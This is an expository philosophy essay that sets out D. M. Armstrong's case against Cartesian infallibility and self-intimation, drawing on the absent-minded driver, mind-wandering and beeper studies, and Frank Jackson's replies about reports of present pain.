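# Can We Be Wrong About Our Own Present Mental States? Armstrong's Case Against Cartesian Self-Knowledge

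## The Cartesian view and Armstrong's alternative

Introspection is the way a person forms beliefs about their own current mental states without inferring them from their outward behaviour. A woman who notices that she has a headache, or that her mind has drifted to lunch, is introspecting. If she sees her scowl in a mirror and concludes that she must be angry, she has learned something about her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) observes that few would call this introspection. Anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way. Some philosophers have hoped to base other knowledge on introspection, and both philosophers and psychologists use people's reports of their own minds as evidence about what minds are like. Whether introspection should be used in these ways depends a good deal on how it can fail.

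The Cartesian view, named after René Descartes (1596–1650), is that we cannot be wrong about our own present mental states or fail to notice them. The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong rejected both claims in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968). He thought that introspection is a kind of perception directed inwards and that, like eyesight, it can miss things or misrepresent them.

### What Descartes himself claimed

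In the Second Meditation, Descartes supposes that a powerful deceiver is misleading him, so that any of his beliefs about the outside world could be false. Even if he is dreaming and there is no light, noise or heat, it still seems to him that he sees light, hears noise and feels heat, and he says this "cannot be false". He treats doubting, understanding, affirming, denying, desiring and imagining the same way. These are all episodes going on while he thinks about them. The list doesn't include his character or any jealousy he has hidden from himself, and the passage doesn't address whether a mind notices everything that goes on in it.

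He comes closer to that question in the Fourth Replies, his answers to the theologian Antoine Arnauld (in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*). Arnauld had asked how Descartes could get from "I am aware of nothing in my essence except thinking" to "there is nothing else in my essence". Descartes grants that "there may be much within me that I'm not yet aware of". For example, at that stage of the *Meditations*, he had not yet noticed the mind's power to move the body or its union with the body. Elsewhere in the Replies, he holds that no thought can occur in us without our being aware of it at that moment. So he allows that we can be unaware of aspects of the mind's nature and powers, but not of its current thoughts.

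Descartes also allows some error about sensations. He tells Arnauld that the idea of cold is so obscure that it may lead one to judge that cold is something positive in the world when it is only an absence of heat. A patient with dropsy feels thirst and wrongly judges that a drink will do him good. These mistakes are about the world or the body, and Descartes never suggests that the sensation itself might be missing.

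The view that later writers attack as Cartesian is broader than Descartes's own. It covers every mental state, including hidden desires, and rules out both ignorance and error. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, collected eleven passages on self-knowledge from Descartes to the 1960s and found that only one, by David Hume, excludes ignorance. Hume wrote that the mind's actions and sensations must "appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear". An argument that defeats the Cartesian view about hidden desires may therefore not affect what Descartes claims in the Second Meditation.

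### Two theses, two kinds of error

Let M be some mental state, such as an itch or a fit of anger.

- **Infallibility**: necessarily, if you believe that you are now in M, you are in M. If a man on a bus believes that his left leg itches, then he has an itch.
- **Self-intimation**: necessarily, if you are in M, you believe or know that you are. If the man has an itch, it cannot escape him.
- **Privileged access**: you are better placed than other people to know whether you are in M. His neighbour on the bus has to guess from his fidgeting whether he is worrying about his job; he can normally just say.

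The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* limits the infallibility thesis to beliefs that someone forms by introspecting, because people can also form false beliefs about their own minds from testimony. In its example, a usually reliable friend falsely accuses you of being angry with her, and you believe her.

Infallibility is the claim that a subject's introspective belief that she is in a mental state entails that she is in that state. Self-intimation is the converse claim, that being in the state entails believing by introspection that she is in it. Neither claim follows from the other, and a different kind of mistake refutes each. An *omission*, in which the subject is in a state but does not notice it, refutes self-intimation. The standard example is a driver who "comes to" after miles of driving on autopilot. Omissions do not refute infallibility, however many there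 are, because the subject has formed no belief that could be false. A *false belief*, in which the subject believes she is in a state that she is not in, refutes infallibility but not self-intimation, because there was no state for her to miss.

Denials are a slightly awkward case. An angry man who shouts "I am not angry!" and means it is plainly mistaken. Under these definitions his mistake is an omission, because he has missed a state he is in rather than credited himself with one he lacks. If he adds that he feels perfectly calm, he also has a false belief.

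The two errors can also occur together. Alston describes an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter out of society to stop her from becoming a rival. The mother sincerely denies wanting this and says she only wants to protect the girl from harm. She has a desire she does not know about, and she credits herself with a motive she lacks, or has less strongly than she supposes. Alston invented this case and claims only that such cases seem possible. It also concerns desires and beliefs, which affect conduct over months and so give other people plenty of evidence. He concedes that defenders of strong self-knowledge have a stronger case about sensations and passing thoughts, and most of the serious argument is about those.

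Philosophers use the terms in this literature in different senses. When Armstrong asked in 1963 whether introspective knowledge is "incorrigible", he meant what infallibility means here, that a mistaken sincere report is logically impossible. He used "indubitable" for the same thing. Norman Malcolm and Sydney Shoemaker also used "incorrigible" that way, while Thomas Nagel used it for something close to self-intimation. Alston reserves it for a weaker idea he finds in A. J. Ayer, that nobody else could ever *show* that I am mistaken about my present thoughts and feelings. A false belief that no one could show to be false would be incorrigible in Alston's sense but still a counterexample to infallibility.

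### Inner sense

Armstrong (1968) begins *Introspection*, the fifteenth chapter of his book, with an account of ordinary perception. He holds that, eccentric cases aside, to perceive is to get information or misinformation about one's surroundings. On this account, perception is the acquiring of beliefs, some of them wrong, rather than a searchlight that makes contact with its object. Introspection is the same sort of event with a different subject matter, "the getting of information or misinformation about the current state of our mind".

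On this account, there are two mental states where a Cartesian might see one, such as anger and the awareness of that anger. Armstrong insists that the two are always distinct, because a mental state can no more be aware of itself than "a man can eat himself up". (Elsewhere he uses this distinctness to argue against infallibility.) The awareness of anger may itself be the object of a further awareness, and so on, but because a mind is finite, the series must end with an awareness that the person is not aware of.

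Armstrong was a materialist who held that mental states are states of the brain, so he could make the same point in mechanical terms. On his account, introspection is a process in which the brain scans itself. One scanning operation may scan another, but the last one in the chain is unscanned. Although a further operation could in principle scan it, at any given moment at least one thing is happening in the mind that its owner is not aware of. If this account is right, full self-intimation fails even without the example of the forgetful driver.

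Armstrong's comparison with perception implies more ordinary omissions. A person looking at a room fails to see many of its features. Similarly, Armstrong argues, she has mental states, and features of mental states, that she does not perceive, and these are her unconscious states. She only just notices some other states, which fall in a twilight zone between the conscious and the unconscious.

Armstrong also models introspective error on perceptual error. When a walker mistakes a bush for a bear, a real bush causes his perception, but he misidentifies it. In Armstrong's parallel case, a man's fear causes him to believe that he is angry. On this view, someone who makes an introspective error is normally misclassifying a real mental state. This is a fairly modest kind of error, and a defender of Descartes might reply that the man is at least right that he is in some agitated state.

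A natural objection is that we see with eyes but have no organ for introspection. Armstrong agrees that we have none, so he models introspection on the sense of one's own body instead of on vision. We feel where our limbs are without directing any organ at them, and each of us can feel only one body this way. He regards the privacy of both bodily sense and introspection as an empirical accident. In his view, telepathy, if it existed, would be direct awareness of someone else's mind.

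C. B. Martin also objected that we often perceive something without believing it, as when a round pond looks elliptical to someone who knows its shape, but we never seem to introspect something without believing it. Armstrong replied that we learn to distrust our eyes largely because other people can look at the same pond, whereas no one else looks at my anger. He expected that someone with a far better science of the brain could seem to himself to be angry while knowing that he was afraid. Although this is a reasonable reply, if nobody can yet correct introspection in this way, then in 1968 Armstrong could argue that such errors were possible but had few confirmed examples.

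The inner-sense model is no longer the default among philosophers, and Kriegel writes in *A New Perceptual Theory of Introspection* that colleagues often treat it as dead. Some critics think it makes the tie between a state and our awareness of it too loose, and others think too close. Kriegel defends a version on which introspecting *feels* like perceiving, but he doubts that philosophical argument alone can show that it *works* like perceiving, since there is no obvious sign of a dedicated organ with sensory receptors. Armstrong's reply about bodily sense only partly answers this objection, because bodily sense does have receptors, in the muscles and joints. But his case against the Cartesian view requires only a state, a separate belief about that state, and a causal process between them that sometimes fails.

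### Being aware of anger as anger

Armstrong thought that animals and small children probably introspect, although they cannot report it. To work out what would show that a creature without language is aware of its own anger, he imagines a person who can tell by touch whether a material is brittle. If she only sorts samples into a brittle pile and a non-brittle pile, she shows that she can detect a difference, but not that she takes it to be a difference in brittleness. She shows that when she can also tell things that shatter from things that do not, and handles the brittle samples gently so that they will not break.

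The test for anger has the same structure:

1. The creature behaves differently towards itself when it is angry and when it is not, in some way that goes beyond the angry behaviour itself. Armstrong's deliberately artificial example is pressing a button that lights a red lamp when, and only when, one is angry.
2. It can tell angry behaviour from other behaviour, in itself and in others.
3. It connects the two. Having picked out the occasions on which it is angry, it does something that helps or hinders the expression of anger in particular, such as putting its head in cold water or speaking soothingly to itself.

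A creature with only the button has a reliable detector but has not shown that it understands what it detects. The third step justifies the words "as anger". The lamp also illustrates both errors, an omission when it is dark during anger and something like a false belief when it is lit without anger.

A creature could pass all three steps of the test by noticing its own clenched jaw, which would be inference from behaviour, not introspection. To rule this out, one would want to test anger that the creature does not express. Armstrong admits that it is tricky to teach the discrimination in such cases and to check whether the creature has learned it. He adds that the discrimination might be accurate even if nobody could easily confirm it.

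### Why materialists had a stake

In the late 1950s, sensation was the hard case for materialism. J. J. C. Smart, quoted in *Mind-Body Identity, Incorrigibility and Conceptual Revision* (Cohen, 1973), wrote that sensations seemed to be "the one sort of thing left outside the physicalist picture", but that he could not believe they really were. He proposed that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes. Cohen explains that correlation would not be enough, because a materialist wants to say that a pain is nothing over and above what happens in the brain.

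Kurt Baier replied to Smart in *Smart on Sensations* (1962). According to *What certainty teaches* (Bogardus, 2011), Baier argued that materialism about the mind entails that introspection is fallible, so you might be wrong that you are in pain even when it seems to you that you are. This looked like serious trouble for Smart, because very many philosophers then accepted that introspection is infallible. Armstrong responded in 1963 by accepting that introspection is fallible and remaining a materialist.

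Bogardus gives a general reason why the implication should hold if introspection is a causal process. Such a process takes time and involves several steps, and any causal series can go wrong. He illustrates this with a crude mechanism that reads sentences in a "consciousness box" and writes matching sentences, of the form "I am aware that p", in a "belief box". A clever enough surgeon could tamper with it so that the consciousness box contained "there is fierce pain" while the belief box contained a denial of any pain. This doesn't imply that such breakdowns are common, and Armstrong himself says that introspective awareness may regularly amount to knowledge.

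Infallibility now has very few defenders, but the argument from materialism to fallibility can still be reversed and used against materialism. Bogardus thinks most philosophers still hold the weaker view that introspection cannot be *radically* wrong, and he argues that causal accounts of introspection imply that it can be. He is much more confident that he can be certain he is not in fierce pain than he is that materialism is true, so he rejects materialism. Armstrong was more confident of materialism, so he gave up the certainty. The link between materialism and fallibility cannot settle which of them is right, because it only shows what each must give up. Someone undecided about materialism has to look at particular mental states and reports.

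## The driver who comes to: failing to notice one's own mental activity

Armstrong's best-known example of someone failing to notice his own mental activity is a driver on a long, monotonous road. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* he describes how a driver can "come to" and realise that he has driven for miles "without consciousness of the driving, or perhaps of anything else". Yet he has kept the car on the road throughout, and may have changed gear or braked. Osborn and Blackmore (2006) collected accounts of this by questionnaire and found that it happens mostly to experienced drivers on familiar routes.

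Spelled out, the argument against self-intimation goes like this:

1. The driver was perceiving the road. He steered round the bends, and if he had perceived nothing, Armstrong writes, "the car would have ended in the ditch".
2. He was not aware of perceiving it. When he comes to, the last few miles are a blank to him.
3. So he was in a mental state, seeing the road, that he did not notice.
4. Self-intimation implies that this cannot happen, so self-intimation is false.

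A passenger could confirm the first premise without asking the driver anything. Nearly all the disagreement is about the second, which depends on what the driver says afterwards about a period he cannot remember.

### Three kinds of consciousness

Armstrong returned to the case in *What Is Consciousness?* (1981), now with a long-distance truck driver, to separate three things that people call consciousness. A person has *minimal consciousness* whenever any mental activity is going on in him. Armstrong's example is someone who falls asleep with a mathematical problem unsolved and wakes up knowing the answer, so some thinking must have happened overnight. *Perceptual consciousness* is awareness of one's surroundings and body. The truck driver has it, but the sleeper does not. *Introspective consciousness* is awareness of one's current mental states, which Armstrong explains by his inner-sense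 model. The truck driver lacks it until he comes to.

Armstrong also thought that this third kind was consciousness in the central sense. Stoljar, in *Armstrong’s Just-so story about Consciousness* (2021), reconstructs Armstrong's reasoning: the truck driver lacks consciousness in the central sense, what he lacks is introspective consciousness, so the two are the same.

This is a further claim, and the case against the Cartesian view doesn't need it. Self-intimation is false if the driver saw the road without noticing that he saw it. Some criticism of Armstrong applies only to the further claim. Stephens (1988), in *Unconscious sensations*, argues that the distinction between perceptual and introspective consciousness fails to explain Armstrong's own examples of unconscious sensation, because the real puzzle is how a sensation can be unconscious at the perceptual level. If Stephens is right,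 Armstrong has not explained how unconscious sensations are possible, but they could still exist.

### Forgetting, inattention, or no fact at all

Perhaps the driver knew all along that he was seeing the road and then forgot. H. D. Lewis defends a similar view in *Some Recent Objections to Dualism*, one of his Gifford lectures. He says we are aware of many things at the margin of our attention without taking special note of them, and they make no lasting impression. A man who walks home by his usual route may remember very little of the journey, yet nobody thinks he walked like a machine. Lewis also uses Armstrong's ditch example against him. He doubts that anyone could perceive and act purposively without being in some sense conscious of doing so, and he thinks a truly automatic driver would crash.

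The point about crashing is weak, because it shows only that the driver perceived the road, which Armstrong had already said. Lewis would also have to show that steering requires awareness of one's own seeing, and he gives no reason to think so. His point about memory is stronger. A driver looking back on a blank stretch cannot tell whether he was unaware of his seeing at the time or was aware of it and forgot. Armstrong also connected awareness with memory, suggesting in 1981, as a psychological hypothesis, that we are unlikely to remember mental activity that introspection does not monitor. The driver would then forget his seeing because he never noticed it, but his testimony is also consistent with his having noticed it and forgotten.

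If Lewis is right, the example does not refute self-intimation. He holds that the awareness is part of having the experience, not a belief or anything we tell ourselves. But an awareness that produces no belief at the time and no memory afterwards would be very hard for anyone to detect or rule out. It is also doubtful whether this is still self-intimation as defined earlier, which requires the subject to believe or know that he is in the state.

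A second reading, which Stoljar takes from Lycan and Ryder (2003), is that the driver was not paying attention to the road. He was in some sense aware of the road, the gears and the brakes, but he did not attend to them, and many people think that attention is part of what turns mere awareness into consciousness. If they are right, the driver lacked ordinary consciousness of the road as well as awareness of his own mind, and we cannot tell from the example which of these absences makes him seem unconscious.

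This reading weakens Armstrong's claim about the central sense of consciousness much more than his case against self-intimation. Stoljar agrees with him that the driver was not introspectively aware of his own mental states, so the driver still had a perception he did not notice. A Cartesian could restrict self-intimation to *conscious* states and add that unattended seeing is not conscious. That restriction is reasonable and probably closer to what Descartes meant by a thought, but the reply works only if people have no conscious experience of things they are not attending to.

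The third reading draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts theory, which holds that the brain processes many things in parallel and that there is no central place where some of them become conscious. Osborn and Blackmore apply this to the driver and suggest that, until someone asks him, there may be no fact about whether he was conscious of the driving or of the radio. He settles the matter afterwards, in a way that depends on the question.

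They tested this with a driving game. Seventeen people drove a simulated car around Edinburgh for 20 minutes while listening to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* through headphones. Sixteen times per drive, a light on the screen or a buzzer in the headphones prompted them to say what they had been aware of just before. If the prompt influences the answer, the light should produce more answers about driving than the buzzer. The type of prompt made almost no difference. Driving was the subject of 74 of 128 answers after the light (58%) and 70 of 127 after the buzzer (55%).

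Osborn and Blackmore accept that this did not support Dennett's theory. It doesn't refute the theory either, since a light and a buzzer may be too weak to sway anyone's answer, and a racing game demands more attention than a quiet motorway. The no-fact reading does little to help the Cartesian anyway. On this reading, it is not a fact that the driver was unaware of his seeing, so Armstrong loses his counterexample. But it is also not a fact that the driver was aware of it, as self-intimation requires.

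So only the forgetting reading leaves self-intimation standing in full. The inattention reading leaves a version restricted to conscious states.

### What Armstrong thought could not go unnoticed

Armstrong thought that a mind could not be oblivious to everything it does. He defined a purpose as a mental cause that is sensitive to information. A man's desire to go to the pub gets him out of the door, and what he sees on the way determines where he turns next. When he does a sum in his head, the stages of the calculation are his own thoughts, so Armstrong argues that he must become aware of the stage he has reached to know what to do next. He concluded that introspection is "a logical precondition of teleological mental behaviour", meaning mental behaviour directed at a goal. Driving can go on unnoticed because the feedback comes from the road rather than from the driver's own thoughts.

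He offered this as an answer to biologists and psychologists who ask what consciousness is for. Stoljar sets it out as an argument:

- Purposive mental activity has a biological function. For example, an animal that can try out responses in imagination may choose a better one.
- Introspective consciousness is necessary for purposive mental activity.
- So introspective consciousness has a biological function.

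As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. A heart has to be located in space to pump blood, but being located in space is not one of its functions. Stoljar thinks Armstrong could perhaps repair this, and directs his main criticism at the second premise.

Stoljar distinguishes two ways in which a mental state can be sensitive to information. Suppose you want a drink and then learn that you already have one in your hand. If learning this is enough to end the desire, the desire has *first-order* sensitivity. If the desire ends only when you are also introspectively aware of having learned it, it has *second-order* sensitivity. Armstrong's premise needs the second-order kind, but his examples support only the first. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 works out that 7 times 6 is 42 and adds 60. Her mind, as Stoljar says, is on the mathematics and not on her psychology. She needs the 42 for the next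 step, but she doesn't seem to need the further thought that she is thinking of 42.

Armstrong himself had raised the similar difficulty that people sometimes solve complex problems in their sleep. He replied that the sleeper is aware of his thinking but not aware of being aware of it. Stoljar finds this reply implausible. It also fits badly with the 1981 essay, where Armstrong says the sleeping mathematician has only minimal consciousness.

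Stoljar points out that almost all purposive activity, including the physical kind, involves some mental activity. The truck driver has to bring together what he sees, where he is going and when to brake. If purposive mental activity always required introspection, the driver would have needed some too, and Armstrong's limit would rule out his own best example. It seems safer to claim that introspection is useful for recovering one's place in a train of thought, but not necessary for every train of thought. Someone interrupted halfway through a sum, for example, may have to ask herself where she had got to, and answering that does seem to take introspection.

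### Interrupting people whose minds have wandered

The driver looks back over miles of driving, but psychologists can shorten the interval to seconds by interrupting people and asking what was on their minds just before. Much of this work concerns mind wandering during reading, when the eyes keep moving over the page but the reader is thinking about something else. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, a meta-analysis, estimates that readers' minds wander for around 20–40% of reading time.

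*What breaks the flow of reading?* describes two ways researchers measure mind wandering. In the *self-caught* method, readers report whenever they notice that their thoughts have left the text. In the *probe-caught* method, the experimenter interrupts them and asks whether they were processing the text. Only the self-caught method requires *meta-awareness*, which means explicitly noticing what one's mind is doing at the moment. If readers always noticed their minds wandering and promptly reported it, probes would hardly ever find unreported mind wandering.

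Unlike the driver, probed readers may still remember the thought. *Mind-blanking* bases its probes on the assumption that people can report mental contents they had not noticed at the time, and cites earlier work in support. Suppose a reader says that she was planning dinner and hadn't realised it. If this is a case of forgetting, she remembered the thought about dinner but forgot, within a few seconds, that she had been aware of it. That is possible, but it is a less natural explanation than saying that the driver forgot a dull stretch of road. Such reports also suggest that Armstrong's hypothesis about memory was too strong, at least over short intervals.

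Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009), in *Lost in the Sauce*, used both methods to study the effects of alcohol. Fifty-four male social drinkers drank either a placebo or 0.82 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, which is between four and five standard American drinks for an 80-kilogram man. They then did a reading task. Those who had drunk alcohol were significantly more likely to say, when probed, that they were zoning out. Once the researchers had accounted for this increase, they found that alcohol also made people less likely to catch themselves zoning out.

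The adjustment matters because a mind that wanders more has more episodes to catch. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a sober reader drifts off ten times and a drinker twenty, and each catches five episodes. The sober reader has missed five and the drinker fifteen. In the press release *New Pitt Study on Alcohol Reveals Drinkers Not Only Zone Out*, the University of Pittsburgh took the result to suggest that one process causes a thought to occur and another allows the person to notice it. Armstrong would expect this if awareness of a state is a separate state with its own causes. But a self-caught report requires the reader to notice the lapse *and* bother to report it, and alcohol might affect whether they bother. The study also included only men, and both measures rely on what the participants said.

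Eye movements provide a check that doesn't come from the reader's report. In Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler's *Eye movements during mindless reading* (2010), four Pittsburgh undergraduates each read *Sense and Sensibility* in a dozen or more one-hour sessions. During mindless reading, their eyes rested longer on each point, and how long they rested depended less on the properties of the words. Franklin, Schooler and Smallwood (2011) explain that the time spent looking at a word depended on features such as its length and how common it was, and that this dependence was weaker just before off-task reports than before on-task ones.

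*Oculometric variations during mind wandering* adds that Reichle and colleagues saw erratic eye movements immediately before readers caught themselves mind wandering. This bears on self-intimation because it suggests that something had changed before the reader reported anything. The study had only four readers, though each read for many hours. The eye movements also show only that the reader had stopped processing the text normally, not whether she was aware of it.

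### How far to trust the probes

In *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?*, Polychroni, Konishi and colleagues (2025) had participants press a key in time with a square that appeared at a regular rhythm. In occasional probes, they asked participants whether they had just been mind wandering and, if so, whether they had been aware of it. The 40 people in the first experiment reported mind wandering at 51% of probes and said they had been unaware of it in 38% of those cases. For the 111 people in the second, the figures were 44% and 34%. If these reports are accurate, participants failed to notice their own mind wandering at roughly one probe in six.

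The experiments also give a reason not to take the figures quite at face value. In the first one, participants regularly saw a green or red circle that supposedly showed how well they were doing but was actually random. The odds of reporting mind wandering were about one and a half times as high after a red circle as after a green one. In the second experiment, the researchers secretly delayed some of the squares so that it seemed to participants that they had pressed too early. This raised the odds by about a fifth. Actual performance did not explain either effect. People seem to work out whether their minds had wandered partly from how well they think they did, which is inference rather than introspection on the definition used here.

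Some of the reported mind wandering may therefore never have happened. Conversely, a false green circle might have persuaded someone who had drifted off that he had been concentrating. But the reports were not just guesses from feedback, since people's timing was more irregular before they reported mind wandering. The researchers also note that other studies have linked such reports to distinct brain patterns and changes in the pupils.

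There is much less independent evidence for the reports of *unawareness*. Irregular timing distinguished mind wandering from concentration, but in both experiments it failed to distinguish wandering that people said they had noticed from wandering they said they had not. False feedback had no significant effect on these answers in the first experiment. The delays had a small effect in the second, but it disappeared in a reduced sample. The experiments therefore provide an independent check on whether people's minds had wandered, but almost none on whether they had noticed. The driver's case raises the same problem over a much longer interval.

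How often people fail to notice probably depends on the task. In a 2026 study, *Mind-wandering in China and the UK*, participants doing a number-writing task were typically aware that their minds were wandering and let them wander. The researchers suggest that participants may have done this on purpose because the task gave them little motivation. People can therefore notice an episode without reporting it, so probes need to include a separate question about awareness, as Polychroni and colleagues' did.

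What the person missed also matters. Armstrong wrote in 1968 that when he is "lost in thought" he is still conscious of his thoughts. A reader planning dinner may be aware of thinking about dinner and fail to notice only that she has stopped following the book. *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* (2025) describes meta-awareness as intermittent monitoring that can pick up one aspect of an experience but not another. In one of its examples, someone on a long drive knows that he has been thinking about his partner but has not explicitly noticed the sadness that goes with it. Missing the sadness would be an omission even if he was aware of every thought. The reader's case would be an omission only if she missed the thought itself, rather than just the fact that it was off the subject.

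### Are unattended things experienced at all?

Cartesians retreated from the driver case by saying that unattended seeing is not conscious. In *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, Schwitzgebel (2007) tried to find out whether people have experiences outside their attention. On what he calls the *rich* view, you feel your shoes and hear the traffic all day, however faintly. On the *thin* view, you experience neither whenever you are absorbed in something else. Schwitzgebel complains that both sides, including Armstrong, rely mostly on intuition. Armstrong seems to have thought it evident that the absent-minded driver has no visual experience.

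You cannot settle this by checking whether you can feel your feet now, because asking the question draws your attention to them. Schwitzgebel compares this to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. To avoid this problem, Schwitzgebel gave 21 people a beeper that went off at unpredictable intervals of up to about an hour. He asked them to note what they had been experiencing at the last undisturbed moment before each beep. Different groups reported on their whole experience, on vision, on the far right of the visual field, on touch, or on touch in the left foot. He then interviewed them at length about an average of 17 samples each.

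| Experience reported just before the beep | People | Median share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Any visual experience | 13 | 100% |
| Far right of the visual field | 4 | 63% |
| Any tactile or bodily experience | 8 | 76.5% |
| Touch in the left foot | 4 | 49% |

The four people behind the last median differed widely, reporting that they felt their left foot in 16%, 18%, 80% and 92% of samples. When people denied having had an experience, Schwitzgebel checked what they meant by asking whether a twin with no visual experience at all, not even of blackness, could have had the same experience at that moment. They mostly said yes.

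If these reports are accurate, both views are wrong. People sometimes have no experience of their feet, but they feel them much more often than attention would explain, since it is hard to believe that anyone attends to his left foot half the time, or even 16% of the time. The Cartesian retreat would then be in difficulty, because its defender would have to say that people believe or know they are having each conscious experience that falls outside their attention. Lewis would presumably say something like this about awareness at the margin.

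But Schwitzgebel doubts that the reports are accurate. Wearing the beeper may have made people think about their feet more than usual. They may have reported an experience that the beep itself produced, or described what was in front of them instead of what they had experienced. These errors would make experience look richer than it is. On the other hand, people may prefer to give mixed answers and may have missed subtle experiences. Several described a general sense of their body's position that could include the foot without making it stand out.

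Participants' starting opinions had only a weak, statistically insignificant relation to what they reported, which gave him some reassurance about bias. Eleven had started out favouring the rich view and ten the thin one, and by the end all of them held some sort of moderate view.

Memory remains a problem even with the beeper, which cuts the delay to about a second but can't eliminate it. Someone who examined her experience while it was happening could create the experience by checking for it, as opening a refrigerator turns on its light. People can fail to notice that a stranger they are talking to has been replaced by someone else while two men carried a door between them. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to expect better memory for unattended experience than for unattended surroundings. A person who says she felt nothing in her left foot may therefore have felt something and forgotten it before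 she could answer.

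## "I am in pain now": Armstrong's arguments that a present report can be false

A woman with toothache who says "I am in pain now" is making a positive claim about her mind, so if she is wrong, she has a false belief and we are not infallible about our present mental states. She has also had no time to forget anything, whereas a driver who remembers nothing of the last few miles may have noticed what he was seeing and then forgotten it.

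Pain is a hard test for Armstrong because it is one of the states people seem least likely to get wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain*, people often think of pains and other bodily sensations as self-intimating and as a source of incorrigible knowledge. If Armstrong can show that the woman's report could be false, he should have little trouble with reports of other states.

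In a 1963 paper, *Is Introspective Knowledge Incorrigible?*, Armstrong tried to show that a report of one's own present mental state can be false. He returned to the subject in the sixth chapter of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*, under the heading "The alleged indubitability of consciousness". The philosopher Frank Jackson wrote the best-known reply, *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?* (1973). He concluded that nobody had yet produced a decisive argument against infallibility. He did not claim to prove it, but he wanted to counter the widespread belief that it was not worth taking seriously.

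Jackson defended a narrower thesis than the Cartesian one. It covers only being in pain, having an itch, having a red after-image "and the like", so someone who is wrong about his own jealousy is not a counterexample. The thesis is still a claim about logic, so a single possible exception would refute it, however far-fetched. For the same reason, it would not be proved even if nobody had ever been wrong about a pain.

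### A fraction of a second ago

Suppose the woman says, "I was in pain a few seconds ago." Armstrong thought she could not be wrong about this in practice, but that error was logically possible because memories can be false. He argued that we can make sense of her being mistaken even if the pain was only "the merest fraction of a second in the past". Anyone who defends infallibility has to say that the same mistake about a present pain is a contradiction. Armstrong doubted that a fraction of a second could make so much difference.

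Jackson replied that it often does. He was certain that the brown table he was writing on had also been brown a millionth of a second earlier. That certainty depends on how tables behave, since a table that changed colour in a millionth of a second would be astonishing but not contradictory. He was also certain that the table was not both brown and not brown at the same moment, which is a matter of logic. The two certainties may feel the same, and he suspected Armstrong had confused how certain we feel with the logical status of what we are certain about.

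This seems right, though in fairness to Armstrong, H. D. Lewis's lecture *Some Recent Objections to Dualism* presents the argument as meant only to make us "suspect the thesis". The past might also be different because a pain that has ended and a later belief about it are separate events, so one can occur without the other. Armstrong and Jackson disagree about whether the same is true of a pain and a belief that occur together, and shortening the interval between them does not help to settle this.

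### How long "now" lasts

Armstrong's second argument starts from the fact that it takes about a second to say "I am in pain now". As the speaker begins the sentence, she cannot be sure that the pain will last until the end of it, because that would be a prediction. As she finishes, she relies on memory for how she felt at the start. Only what Armstrong called the current "introspective instant" could be safe from both kinds of error, and it is over before she can report it. He concluded that her statement can be wrong in the same way as "I have a hand now".

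Jackson thought this confused the sentence with what it expresses. A sentence takes time to say, but the proposition that a speaker is in pain at noon has no duration. Infallibility requires only that if she believes at noon that she is in pain at noon, then she is in pain at noon, however long she takes to report it. H. D. Lewis was not much troubled by the introspective instant either. In *Some Recent Objections to Dualism*, he writes that it is hard to say what "the present" is in any context, and that our awareness of an experience lasts as long as the experience does.

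Jackson's reply saves infallibility about beliefs but not about spoken reports, because the pain may have stopped by the time the woman finishes her sentence. This matters to anyone who uses reports as evidence, since a doctor or psychologist never has access to the belief at noon, only to what the patient says a moment later. A defender of infallibility could accept this and still say that the original belief could not have been false.

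J. H. Chandler argued that memory is still involved, because to describe her sensation as "a pain", the woman has to remember what the word means, and she could misremember. Jackson answered that this shows only that she could be wrong about whether the word applies to her state. A Frenchman who knows no English can believe that he is in pain without having any beliefs about the English word "pain", and dogs presumably believe that they are in pain without having beliefs about any words.

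### "If you can't be wrong, you can't be right either"

Armstrong took a third argument from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. He argued that we can speak of gaining knowledge only where it makes sense to speak of wrongly thinking that we have gained it, and he quoted the slogan "If you can't be wrong, you can't be right either." So if the woman could not possibly be mistaken about her pain, we cannot credit her with getting it right.

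Jackson turned the slogan into a principle that he could test:

- If it is impossible to believe P when P is false, then it is impossible to believe P when P is true.

He then replaced P with "I exist". Nobody can falsely believe that he exists, because he has to exist to believe anything. But people can correctly believe that they exist, so the principle is false. The same example refutes the version that says being right would be *meaningless* rather than impossible.

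Armstrong's supporters could answer that "I exist" is a special case, because my believing it is enough to make it true, whereas believing that I am in pain is not a way of being in pain. This answer has some merit, but it abandons the slogan. The objection would then rest on the claim that pain and the belief in it are separate, for which Armstrong has another argument.

### Overruled by a brain scan

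Many philosophers have thought that a good enough science of the brain could show that someone was wrong about being in pain. Suppose researchers establish over many years that people have brain state B1 exactly when they believe they are in pain, and brain state B2 exactly when they are in pain. They then scan the woman with toothache and find B1 without B2. This gives them strong evidence both that she believes she is in pain and that she is not in pain.

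Jackson says that this argument often comes up in discussion but does not attribute it to Armstrong. Barz (2021) notes in *The distinct existences argument revisited* that it isn't Armstrong's. But Armstrong says in his chapter *Introspection* that he expects brain science to be able to expose introspective errors.

Jackson accepted that the scan could give this result but denied that it would refute infallibility. He asks us to imagine a mathematician who has never been wrong about whether something is a theorem. The mathematician asserts that T1 is a theorem and that T2 is not, although T1 entails T2. His record gives us strong evidence for T1 and against T2, yet T1 cannot be true without T2. Similarly, we could have strong evidence both that the woman believes she is in pain and that she is not in pain, even if the belief entails the pain. Some of the evidence would have to be misleading,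 and a defender of infallibility would say that the link between B2 and pain had broken down.

Some philosophers thought it unscientific to let one person's word overturn a well-confirmed law about the brain. Jackson replied that any empirical law can be overturned by something, and he saw no reason why honest testimony couldn't do it. If the law is well confirmed, the defender of infallibility has to expect honest testimony against it to be very rare.

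So the scan cannot establish that error is *possible*. But if other arguments show that error is possible, a scan could help identify actual errors, because its result wouldn't depend on what the woman said at the time. It would still depend on what other people had said, since researchers could only have matched B2 with pain by relying, directly or indirectly, on people who said they were in pain. A scan could therefore justify rejecting an occasional report, but if most reports of pain were false, nobody would have had much reason to trust the scan.

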